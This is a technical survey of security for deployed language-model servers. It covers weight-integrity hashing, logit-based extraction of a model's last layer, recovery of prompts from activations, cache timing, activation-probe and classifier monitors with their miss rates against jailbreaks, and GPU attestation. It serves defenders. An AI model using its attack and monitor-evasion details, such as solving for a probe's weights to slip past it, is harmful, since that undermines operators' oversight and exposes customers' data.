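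Spoczynski and Melara (2025) explain in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that an attacker with access to GPU memory can alter the weights after the CPU has checked the file. They describe monitoring after that check as "typically absent or limited". Part of the problem is that a CPU can take several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model.

An operator can hash the weights in memory instead, but can't compare the result directly with the file's hash. vLLM's developers (2026) explain that the engine may split the weights across GPUs, convert them to lower-precision numbers and add padding. The operator therefore needs a reference hash from a trusted server with the same settings. The GPU model and PyTorch version can also matter. LMSYS's daemon doesn't share weights with an engine that differs in either, because the two may have prepared the weights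 differently.

Version labels are weaker evidence than hashes. In both vLLM and SGLang, the caller chooses the label, and according to vLLM's documentation, the engine "doesn't order or check" labels. An attacker who can run code on the server could make it report the expected label, or even the expected hash, so a check is more reliable if it runs outside the process it examines.

### Checks on a running model

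Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry makes hashing faster by doing it on the GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. Any change to the weights changes the final hash. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU, depending on the model and the type of hash. It needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for an 8.6-gigabyte model.

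However, the largest model in these tests had 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Gan and Ghodsi also assumed the attacker would tamper with the model before it reached the GPU, so they didn't test how well Sentry detects later changes, though an operator could rerun the same computation at any time.

Spoczynski and Melara's system is designed to check the model repeatedly, every 30 seconds in one example. An attacker who knew the schedule could still restore the original weights just before each check. The system also can't yet prove that nobody has tampered with the check itself, because that proof depends on future Intel hardware. They argue that operators need to verify an adapter together with its base model, because a malicious adapter would leave the base model's hash unchanged.

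Comparing the server's answers with those of a trusted replica could detect any of the changes in the table, but it is less precise. Cai and colleagues tested several versions of this idea for customers who suspect that a provider has secretly switched to a cheaper model. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from a compressed copy's, where the copy stores its weights as less precise numbers. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% accuracy with text from entirely different models. A statistical test on the answers also missed most compressed copies of the smaller models. Log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token, gave stronger evidence, but many providers don't release them.

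Answers can also differ for legitimate reasons, which makes the comparison harder. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that a provider's temperature setting or default system prompt changes them too. Its method relies on such settings tending to shift all the answers, whereas a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model produces individual answers that look out of place. The company reports that the method detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

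Operators can check their own servers more easily because they know the settings and can see the logits. Even so, SGLang's developers warn that identical weights can give different probabilities when batches or GPU kernels differ. SGLang has a deterministic mode that reduces this variation. vLLM's weight-replacement example includes a validation step that works only if results don't depend on the batch, which currently requires an NVIDIA H100 or newer. On other hardware, an operator could follow GRIEF's rule of ignoring differences between tokens that were almost equally likely.

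Cai and colleagues note that a dishonest provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. A fixed set of questions would also miss an adapter that reacts to a rare trigger. Replaying a random sample of real requests on the replica is harder to evade, but the sample could still miss a rare trigger.

A signed log can help an operator tell an authorised change from an attack. The tools for sending weight updates already include checksums. vLLM's *Delta Weight Sync* describes a checksum for each block of weights. Its default algorithm is fast and detects accidental damage, but not deliberate tampering. A stronger algorithm wouldn't be enough on its own, because anyone who can alter an update can also compute a new checksum. An attacker would need the signer's private key to forge a signature.

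Sentry uses Sigstore, which ties each signature to a verified identity and records it in a log that others can inspect. Sentry can also record a separate hash for each layer, so an operator can see which layers have changed since the last version. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry for finished models, but an operator could sign every live update in the same way. In their tests, signing took about 9 milliseconds once the hash was ready.

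An attacker who writes directly to GPU memory leaves no entry in such a log. But an operator could still detect the change by hashing the weights in memory, because the hash would match none of the signed entries.

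## What reading internal states leaks, and what it lets operators detect

Operators use read access to a running model to hash its weights in memory and to monitor its activations for harmful requests. The same access can reveal part of the model or another customer's text. How much it reveals depends on which values leave the server. Many providers have long returned some information about logits to ordinary customers, and in 2024 researchers showed how much of the model this information reveals.

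### Why logits reveal a model's last layer

A model computes its logits by multiplying a matrix W by the last layer's activation h. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d numbers in h. The vocabulary is normally much larger than d. The first Llama models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, so their 32,000 logits depended on only a few thousand numbers.

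The toy model from the steering example had two tokens. Suppose it has five, and its activations still have two numbers, so d = 2:

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Logit for prompt 2, h = (1, 3) | Logit for prompt 3, h = (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| no | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| always | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 11 |
| never | (−1, 3) | 1 | 8 | −13 |

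An outsider sees the logits but not W or h. The third column of logits is three times the first minus twice the second. The outsider can work out those two multipliers from the "yes" and "no" rows alone, then correctly predict the other three logits for prompt 3. The same method works for any further prompt, because the table of logits has rank 2, meaning every column is a linear combination of the first two.

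For a full-size model, let the columns of Q be the logit vectors for n prompts and the columns of H the matching activations. Then Q = WH, and since W has only d columns, where d is the model's width, the rank of Q can't exceed d. With varied prompts, the rank rises by one for each new prompt until it reaches d, so the outsider can learn the width by finding where the rank stops rising.

The logits also reveal most of W. In the toy example, the first two columns of logits equal W multiplied by the 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are (2, 1) and (1, 3). The outsider doesn't know that small matrix, so they can recover W only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

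In practice, rounding errors keep the rank from levelling off cleanly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues instead looked for a sharp drop in the singular values of Q, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, then found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

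### The attack on OpenAI's models

No commercial service known to Carlini and colleagues returned complete logits. Several returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to tokens of their choice, for example to restrict the output. Each feature is fairly harmless alone, but a customer can combine them to recover every logit.

A large bias B lifts a few unlikely tokens into the top five, next to a reference token R that has no bias. A log-probability y is the biased logit minus a term that is the same for every token in that response, so subtracting one from another removes the term. For a lifted token i,

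z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

where z is the original logit. Each query gives the logits of four tokens relative to R, and the attacker repeats it until the whole vocabulary is covered.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
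| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team extracted the last layer of only the first two models and then deleted the data. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. They estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of about 4,096 and that such an attack would cost under $1,000, so OpenAI's request did little to keep that width private.

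The stolen layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. They also saw no obvious way to extract the preceding layer, because the calculations there are not linear. But the width is a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The attack was also the first to extract exact parameters from a commercial language model through its ordinary interface.

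OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing any request that uses both logit bias and log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A customer can still carry it out by raising a token's bias until the model picks that token, because the bias needed reveals the logit. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when both features were available. A provider could stop the attack by replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, but some customers who use logit bias would lose a feature they need.

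### What commercial APIs return now

Commercial services differ in how much log-probability data they return, and some have become more restrictive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 of the most likely tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented maximum of 20 tokens for OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and the Kimi models that Cloudflare hosts, and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen.

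According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned log-probabilities but Gemini models from 3.0 Pro onwards do not, so the documented maximum of 20 probably applies only to older models. Anthropic's Claude has never returned log-probabilities.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also rejects requests that set temperature, top-k or top-p. The last two settings restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues had warned that temperature and top-k might leak logits over a series of queries, but Anthropic may have removed the settings for an unrelated reason.

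A list of 20 log-probabilities is not enough for the 2024 attack unless the customer can also set a logit bias, because unlikely tokens otherwise never appear in the list. Someone who runs their own server has to consider such combinations themselves, since a reviewer who checked one feature at a time would have approved both features OpenAI offered.

Withdrawing log-probabilities to protect a provider's last layer also harms honest customers. Researchers who use one model to grade another's work rely on them to measure the grader's confidence. Customers also lose a way to check, as Cai and colleagues did, whether a provider has secretly switched to a cheaper model. Finlayson and colleagues could identify a model from one complete set of outputs and detect certain kinds of update.

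### From activations back to the prompt

An operator who serves a model with public weights and returns its full logits also reveals the last layer's activation, because anyone can calculate it from the logits and the weights. In the toy model, the row for "yes" is (1, 0), so the "yes" logit equals the first number in h. The row for "no" is (0, 2), so the "no" logit is twice the second number. Logits of 4 and −6 therefore give h = (4, −3).

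Activations can reveal the text that produced them. In a typical language model, the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. Someone who has a saved activation for every token of a prompt and can run the same model can therefore, in principle, recover the prompt one token at a time. They try each token in the vocabulary as the first token, keep the one whose activation matches, and move on to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes at most 2 million trials, compared with up to 10^100 for guessing the whole prompt at once.

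Recovering a prompt by matching activations one token at a time works only if different tokens produce distinguishable activations, and rounding differences between two servers could make the matching less reliable. Saving only the last token's activation makes recovery harder because the attacker can no longer check one token at a time. But that activation must still contain information about the prompt, or safety monitors couldn't detect anything by reading it.

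Customers who receive activations for their own prompts already know most of the text those activations could reveal, but they may not know the system prompt, which contains the operator's hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. Saved activations from other people's requests are even more sensitive, so operators should restrict access to them as strictly as access to the prompts.

### Timing a shared cache

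An attacker can learn about other people's prompts without an interface for reading internal values. When vLLM reuses cached keys and values from another customer's request, the first token of the answer arrives sooner. A customer could in principle send a guess and time the response to find out whether someone else had recently sent the same text.

The attack is coarse because a guess saves time only if it matches a whole block of the cache, normally 16 tokens. Long private documents would be very hard to guess, but a standard form in which only a name or a diagnosis varies would be much easier. Other traffic also affects response times, and the attacker can't simply repeat a measurement, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

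Carlini and colleagues excluded timing from their analysis, but they cite earlier research in which an attacker on the same server recovered the size of every hidden layer in a model. Disabling debugging features does not prevent such leaks. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent the one described here, but the engine would have to repeat work whenever two customers sent the same text.

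### How an activation probe works

Operators can use the information in activations to detect harmful requests. An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes an activation x, which the model has already computed, and returns

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, b is a constant, and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1. Developers find w and b by training on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

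Suppose w = (1, −1) and b = −3 in the toy model. The activation (2, 1) scores 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, which gives p = 12%. The activation (4, −3) scores 4 + 3 − 3 = 4, which gives p = 98%. If the operator sets the threshold at 50%, the server flags only the second activation.

Instead of using a probe, an operator can send the conversation to a separate language model and ask whether it is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation each method needs. For a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

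A prompt has many tokens, so the developer also has to decide how to combine their scores. Averaging is simplest, but it can hide an attack in a long document. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 4 each, and every harmless token scores −1. With 10 harmless tokens around the request, the average is about 2.3 and the probe flags the prompt. If there are 900,000 harmless tokens instead, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe does not flag it.

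Taking the highest token score solves this problem, but in a harmless document with hundreds of thousands of tokens, any one of them may happen to score high.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard for any classifier to recognise because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions.

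A probe that averaged its scores missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. One that took the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. For further tests, the team chose a compromise that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

The table compares two of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to act as a classifier:

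| Type of input | Kind of error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | Missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
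| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

The chosen probe was not trained on very long prompts, so its improvement on them comes from its new design. The design helped little with attacks rewritten as stories, and the probe still missed more than two-fifths of them. An operator who tested a probe only on short, direct requests would greatly overestimate how well it works. Training on long prompts can also improve a probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive in these experiments.

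Kramár and colleagues also combined the errors into one figure, weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack because nearly all real requests are harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest combined error, 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the chosen probe. Another of the team's probes had an error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, although the team writes that this probe outperformed all the language models.

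The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total in one configuration, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. Their error rates come from test sets, which may differ from live traffic. They also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

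### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The Gemini probes examined only what the user sent. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system that also monitors the model's answer as it appears, to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers had beaten an older system by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by telling the model to answer in code words. A classifier that checks the request and the answer together is more likely to detect either trick.

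Training a probe to classify an unfinished answer is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. A conversation that turns harmful at the end may begin exactly like a harmless one, so a probe trained to label every token of it harmful will learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. In training, they also gave the most weight to the parts of the conversation that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it wasn't penalized for classifying the opening as harmless.

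In the finished system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each conversation. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 past jailbreak conversations, adding the probe improved the classifier more than adding another text classifier did.

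Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost, compared with the old system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
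| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The probe clearly made the system cheaper to run. It is less certain that the probe made the system harder to beat, because the lowest vulnerability rate is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The version with a probe refused slightly more real traffic than the two-stage version without one.

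The last refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the new system normally scores real conversations without affecting the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, far more than the final system flagged. That rate would be too high if the probe refused requests by itself, but it is acceptable for a first stage.

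### A safety check that needs an insecure setting

Operators can also use activations to check whether somebody has removed or weakened a model's safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes AMS, a tool that does this in 10 to 40 seconds per model without needing to generate harmful answers.

AMS runs pairs of similar prompts through the model, such as one about building a bomb and one about building a birdhouse. As with many steering vectors, the difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction:

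separation = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts) / standard deviation

A model passes if the separation is above 3.5. If it is below 2, AMS classifies the model as having no effective safety training. A second test compares the direction with the one from a trusted copy, because some alterations change the direction without reducing the separation.

Messenger tested 14 open models. The first test classified 10 of them correctly (71%) when the thresholds for each model were set using the other 13. Two of the four errors were due more to the labels than to AMS. For instance, an official Mistral model was labeled safety-trained but complied with 95% of harmful requests, so AMS correctly failed it.

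The other two errors were real misses. An altered Gemma model passed the first test with a separation of 4.54 but complied with every harmful request, and only the comparison with a trusted copy exposed it. An altered Llama model called DarkIdol passed both tests but complied with 97% of harmful requests. AMS is also imprecise. It measures three separations for each model, and the margin of error included the pass mark for 26 of the 42 results. Messenger recommends using AMS as a quick first check, then testing the model's behavior.

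AMS itself runs on Hugging Face Transformers, a library for working with models outside a serving engine. Messenger also gives example code for "production deployment" on vLLM, which begins by setting the variable VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION to 1. The example needs this setting to send a Python function to the process that holds the model, where the function installs a forward hook. A process that accepts functions in messages will run whatever code a message contains, the same danger that pickle created in other engines. Messenger explains what the setting is for but doesn't mention any risk.

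The setting poses little risk in a short script on an isolated machine. But if an operator copies it to a public server to get a few activations for a safety check, an attacker who can reach the engine's internal messages may be able to run code there.

The example would cause two other problems on a busy server. It saves the activation to a fixed file in the machine's shared temporary folder, where other programs may be able to read it. It also takes the last row of the layer's output, which could belong to another customer in the same batch. The check would then measure the wrong prompt and save that customer's data.

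Operators can avoid all of this by running AMS on a copy of the model before deployment. They would then need a hash to confirm that the server holds the same weights.

### Raw hooks and fixed probes

Operators can monitor a model's activations in two ways. They can install a general hook that returns raw activations for another program to analyse, or they can build one fixed probe into the engine to read the activations and return only a score.

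IBM's vLLM Hook mostly follows the first design. Ko and colleagues explain that the plug-in either returns the recorded values with the model's answer or saves them to disk, and its analyzer then reduces them to a score. The raw values therefore leave the engine's worker even if the operator wants only the score.

Activations take up far more data than a score. At two bytes per number, the activations of a 46-layer model with a width of 4,096 take up about 377 kilobytes per token, or 3.8 gigabytes for a 10,000-token prompt. A score takes about four bytes. Few monitors would record every layer and token, but a general hook could be set to do so.

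| Who misuses it | General hook | Fixed probe |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who can see the output | May recover the operator's hidden instructions | Can keep rewriting a harmful request until its score falls |
| Someone who obtains saved output | May recover other customers' prompts | Learns which requests looked harmful |
| An insider who can change the settings | Can record more layers, or steer the model if the hook has write access | Can raise the threshold so that the probe flags nothing |

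The fixed probe leaks much less in every case, but its score still needs protection. A linear probe has the same weakness as a model's last layer. Its raw score is w · x + b, which has d + 1 unknowns. If the model is open, an attacker can compute x for any prompt on their own hardware. With a width of 4,096, exact scores for 4,097 suitable prompts would be enough to solve for the probe, and the attacker could look for ways to evade it without sending the operator another request. Returning only "pass" or "flag" would make this much harder, and most customers don't need to see even that.

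Even a probe that returns only one number per request can be misused. Someone who can replace its weights could make it test for signs of illness or political opinions without changing the size of its output. Operators therefore need to control changes to the probe as carefully as changes to the model.

A fixed probe is also harder to improve. To train it to detect a new kind of attack, developers need raw activations from examples of that attack, and the probe doesn't output these. They may also need to retrain it whenever the model changes. In one of the altered Llama models that Messenger examined, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts at one layer had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to the original direction, where 1 means identical. A probe trained on the original model would probably be unreliable on the altered one.

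Developers can get the activations they need by running the examples through a copy of the model on a separate machine. The general hook then stays with the developers, and the public server needs only the finished probe.

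## Removing debug access and proving it by attestation

An operator can leave the general hook, the remote shell and the profiler out of a public server, but customers can't confirm this from the server's answers. The host machine's owner can also ordinarily read a program's memory without a debugging interface. Some processors and GPUs now have features that address both problems. Confidential computing keeps the machine's owner and host software from reading a workload's memory. Attestation produces a hardware-signed report of the software and security mode the machine is running. A client can check this report and refuse to send data to a machine in a debugging mode.

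### How attestation works

On a rented server, the serving engine runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's software can't read. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA added matching protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The GPU can't read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly either. NVIDIA's driver therefore encrypts the data and places it in an area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The host can read the buffer but can't decrypt the data in it. The H100's own memory is not encrypted, but a hardware firewall prevents the host from reading the protected part.

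NVIDIA has published little about the details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced them together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100. They describe attestation roughly as follows:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It also hashes the firmware and important settings. These hashes are called measurements. The GPU combines some of them with its secret to make a second key for signing reports.
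3. A program called the verifier checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
4. The GPU sends the verifier a signed report containing 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and firmware.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's approved values for those versions and compares them with the report. If they match, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

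A signature on the firmware is not enough without attestation. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that NVIDIA may have signed firmware that later turned out to have a vulnerability. Someone who controls the host can also change the GPU's security settings without altering the firmware.

The GPU's report covers the GPU and its driver, but not the serving engine, its plug-ins or the chat template. Those are in the virtual machine, so the CPU has to measure them and sign its own report. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's remote verification service checks the two reports together. A model's owner can wait for the result before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

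A client also needs to know that the report is new, because a dishonest host could change the machine and then reuse an earlier report. To prevent this, the client can send a random number for the hardware to include in the signed report.

### NVIDIA's three GPU modes

NVIDIA gives the H100 three modes: CC-Off, CC-On and CC-DevTools, where CC stands for confidential computing.

| | CC-Off | CC-On | CC-DevTools |
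|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ordinary work | Confidential work | Profiling software written for CC-On |
| Performance counters | Available | Disabled | Available |
| When the GPU accepts work | As soon as the driver is running | After the user marks it as ready | As soon as the driver is running |
| Attestation as a confidential GPU | Not available | Passes if the measurements match | Fails, and the report identifies the mode |

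Developers use performance counters, which record events inside the chip, to find out why a program is slow. NVIDIA disables them in CC-On because they could act as a side channel, letting someone infer secrets from the hardware's behavior without reading the data itself. For example, a counter that tracked memory traffic might reveal roughly how long a customer's conversation was. Go's profiling pages raise the same concern, but here the person reading the figures may own the machine.

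CC-On also closes two debugging routes in the hardware. One is JTAG, a standard interface for testing and debugging chips. The other goes through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians manage a server remotely, even when its main system isn't working. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that technicians can normally use this controller to reach everything in the machine. On a confidential GPU, it can report only the card's general health.

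NVIDIA's descriptions of CC-DevTools are inconsistent. The company's 2023 introduction describes a partial mode with "security protections disabled", but Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encryption and bounce buffers stay on and only the counters become available. Their account is newer and more specific, so it is probably more accurate for current GPUs. A client should reject the mode in either case, because the counters alone can leak information.

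The host chooses the GPU's mode, even though the workload is being protected from the host. A new mode takes effect only after the GPU resets, which erases its memory and encryption keys, so a dishonest owner can't switch to CC-DevTools in the middle of a conversation and profile the data already there. The owner can still start the GPU in that mode before the customer connects, which is why the customer needs the attestation report.

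Operators can easily skip the attestation check by accident. In CC-On, the driver refuses all work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation. In CC-DevTools, the GPU is already marked as ready when it starts. NVIDIA (2025) lists this as a known issue in its release notes and advises users to attest the GPU before giving it any work. A program that only checks whether a job runs successfully would treat a GPU in CC-DevTools as a confidential one.

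### Debug flags on Intel and AMD processors

A virtual machine can also be in a debugging mode when the GPU is not. On Intel processors with TDX, whoever creates a confidential virtual machine can set a debug attribute that lets the host read and change the machine's memory and registers. On AMD processors with SEV-SNP, each virtual machine's policy includes a debug bit. If the bit is on, the host can have the processor decrypt the machine's memory.

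These flags expose much more than NVIDIA's performance counters do. With either one on, the host's owner can read customers' prompts in the virtual machine despite the encryption.

Nobody can change the flags after the virtual machine has started, and the processor includes them in its signed report. However, the flags are separate from the measurement of the software, so a virtual machine in debug mode can have the same software hash as a normal one. A verifier that checks only the hash will accept both.

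### The cost in speed

NVIDIA's headline figure is that confidential computing delivers 98% of normal performance. The company tested a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on its HGX B300 system, using SGLang. It compared CC-On with CC-Off at seven levels of traffic, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests:

| Length of each prompt | Loss of throughput with CC-On | Increase in time between tokens |
|---|---|---|
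| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% | 1.6% to 8.1% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% | 0.9% to 3.7% |

The loss was more than 2% in 12 of the 14 tests and averaged 3.9%, so the headline describes one of the better results. NVIDIA also measured the wait for the first token but left it out of the published table. Still, a 4% loss is small for a company that handles medical records or wants to protect its model weights on rented machines.

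Most of the delay comes from sending work to the GPU, because the driver has to encrypt every instruction. Calculations run at normal speed once the data is on the GPU. CUDA graphs, which launch many kernels at once, therefore save more time than they do on an ordinary GPU. This gives operators another reason to avoid eager mode, which ordinary Python hooks need.

The results depend on recent changes to SGLang and FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels. FlashInfer chooses the fastest kernel by timing several, but the usual timing function doesn't work on confidential GPUs, so developers had to switch to another clock on the chip. Operators running older software may see larger losses.

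### What outside researchers could not establish

Gu and colleagues tested how much the host can still see when an H100 is in confidential mode. They wrote a program that ran on the host and read the GPU's control registers, which are small storage locations for settings and status. In normal mode, 7.94% of the locations returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations (0.02%) returned something else.

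The firewall hides most of the registers. But NVIDIA doesn't publish what the registers do, so Gu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the 1,042 still visible reveal anything important. Some are probably needed to manage the card. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain them.

They also examined the messages between the driver and the processor that manages the GPU. The driver encrypts the contents but leaves other details readable, such as each message's position in the queue. Someone who controls the host can follow this activity and may be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The time that large memory transfers take may also reveal their size. These weaknesses are much less serious than one that exposes prompts, but they show that a GPU can pass attestation and still leak some information.

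Gu and colleagues could not reach a verdict on NVIDIA's CUDA software, which starts most AI calculations, because its code is closed. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA. They tested one H100 at a time, with drivers that are now old, so newer GPUs may behave differently.

When an operator connects eight Hopper GPUs, the data that passes between them is not encrypted. If a model is split across the GPUs, this data includes activations. Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt these connections.

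NVIDIA's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to reach its memory. It also does not cover denial of service, because the owner of a machine can always unplug it. The protection also depends on the processor's confidential virtual machine, since an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can use the GPU as the virtual machine's legitimate owner would. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines.

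### A client checks three machines

Suppose a hospital's software will send patient notes to a server only if three conditions hold. The server's software image must be on a list of approved images, the processor's debug flag must be off, and the GPU must be in CC-On. The software contacts three machines:

| Machine | Image on the approved list? | Processor debug flag | GPU mode | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
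| Ordinary server | Yes | Off | CC-On | Send the notes |
| Profiling server with the same image | Yes | Off | CC-DevTools | Refuse |
| Server whose image contains an activation hook | Yes | Off | CC-On | Send the notes |

The hospital should refuse to use the profiling server, even if it belongs to an honest engineer trying to make the service faster, because the server's owner could read the performance counters while the GPU processes the notes. If the hospital's software checked only the image, it would accept the server.

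The server with the hook passes attestation because somebody put its image on the approved list. The hook might feed an activation probe that detects harmful requests, save every patient's activations to disk, or apply a steering vector that makes the model careless. The hardware would produce an equally valid report in each case, because attestation proves only what is running. Somebody therefore has to inspect the image for harmful behavior before approving it.

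An insider could also add a hook to the ordinary server without changing its attestation report. If SGLang reads its forward hooks from a configuration file outside the measured image, the insider can edit the file and restart the server, and the software hash will not change. The measurement therefore has to cover the start-up options, adapters and chat template, or the image has to reject any that come from outside it.

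Attestation can also miss changes made after start-up. NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event when the workload starts. If the approved image includes a working /update_weights endpoint, someone can replace the model later and the original report will still be valid. An operator can leave the endpoint out of the image or check the weights in memory separately.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

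In Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple has applied the rule against debugging interfaces more strictly than most companies. The service runs large models to handle requests that are too demanding for a customer's iPhone or Mac. Its servers, which Apple calls nodes, use Apple's own hardware and an operating system built for the service.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that the system have no privileged interface that lets staff bypass its privacy protections, even during a serious outage. Staff also must not be able to give themselves more access by loading software onto a running node. Apple reasons that nobody can say in advance what a component may do with customers' data in a debugging session, so the protection can't depend on how staff behave during debugging.

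Apple says it deliberately left remote shells and interactive debugging out of the nodes (quoted in Gruber, 2024). Code-signature checks would already prevent a shell from loading new programs, but Apple considered even a restricted shell too useful to an attacker. The nodes also lack the tools that debuggers need, and nobody can turn on the developer mode found on other Apple devices.

This follows MITRE's advice to leave debugging features out of the production build. Attestation adds evidence that a customer's device can check.

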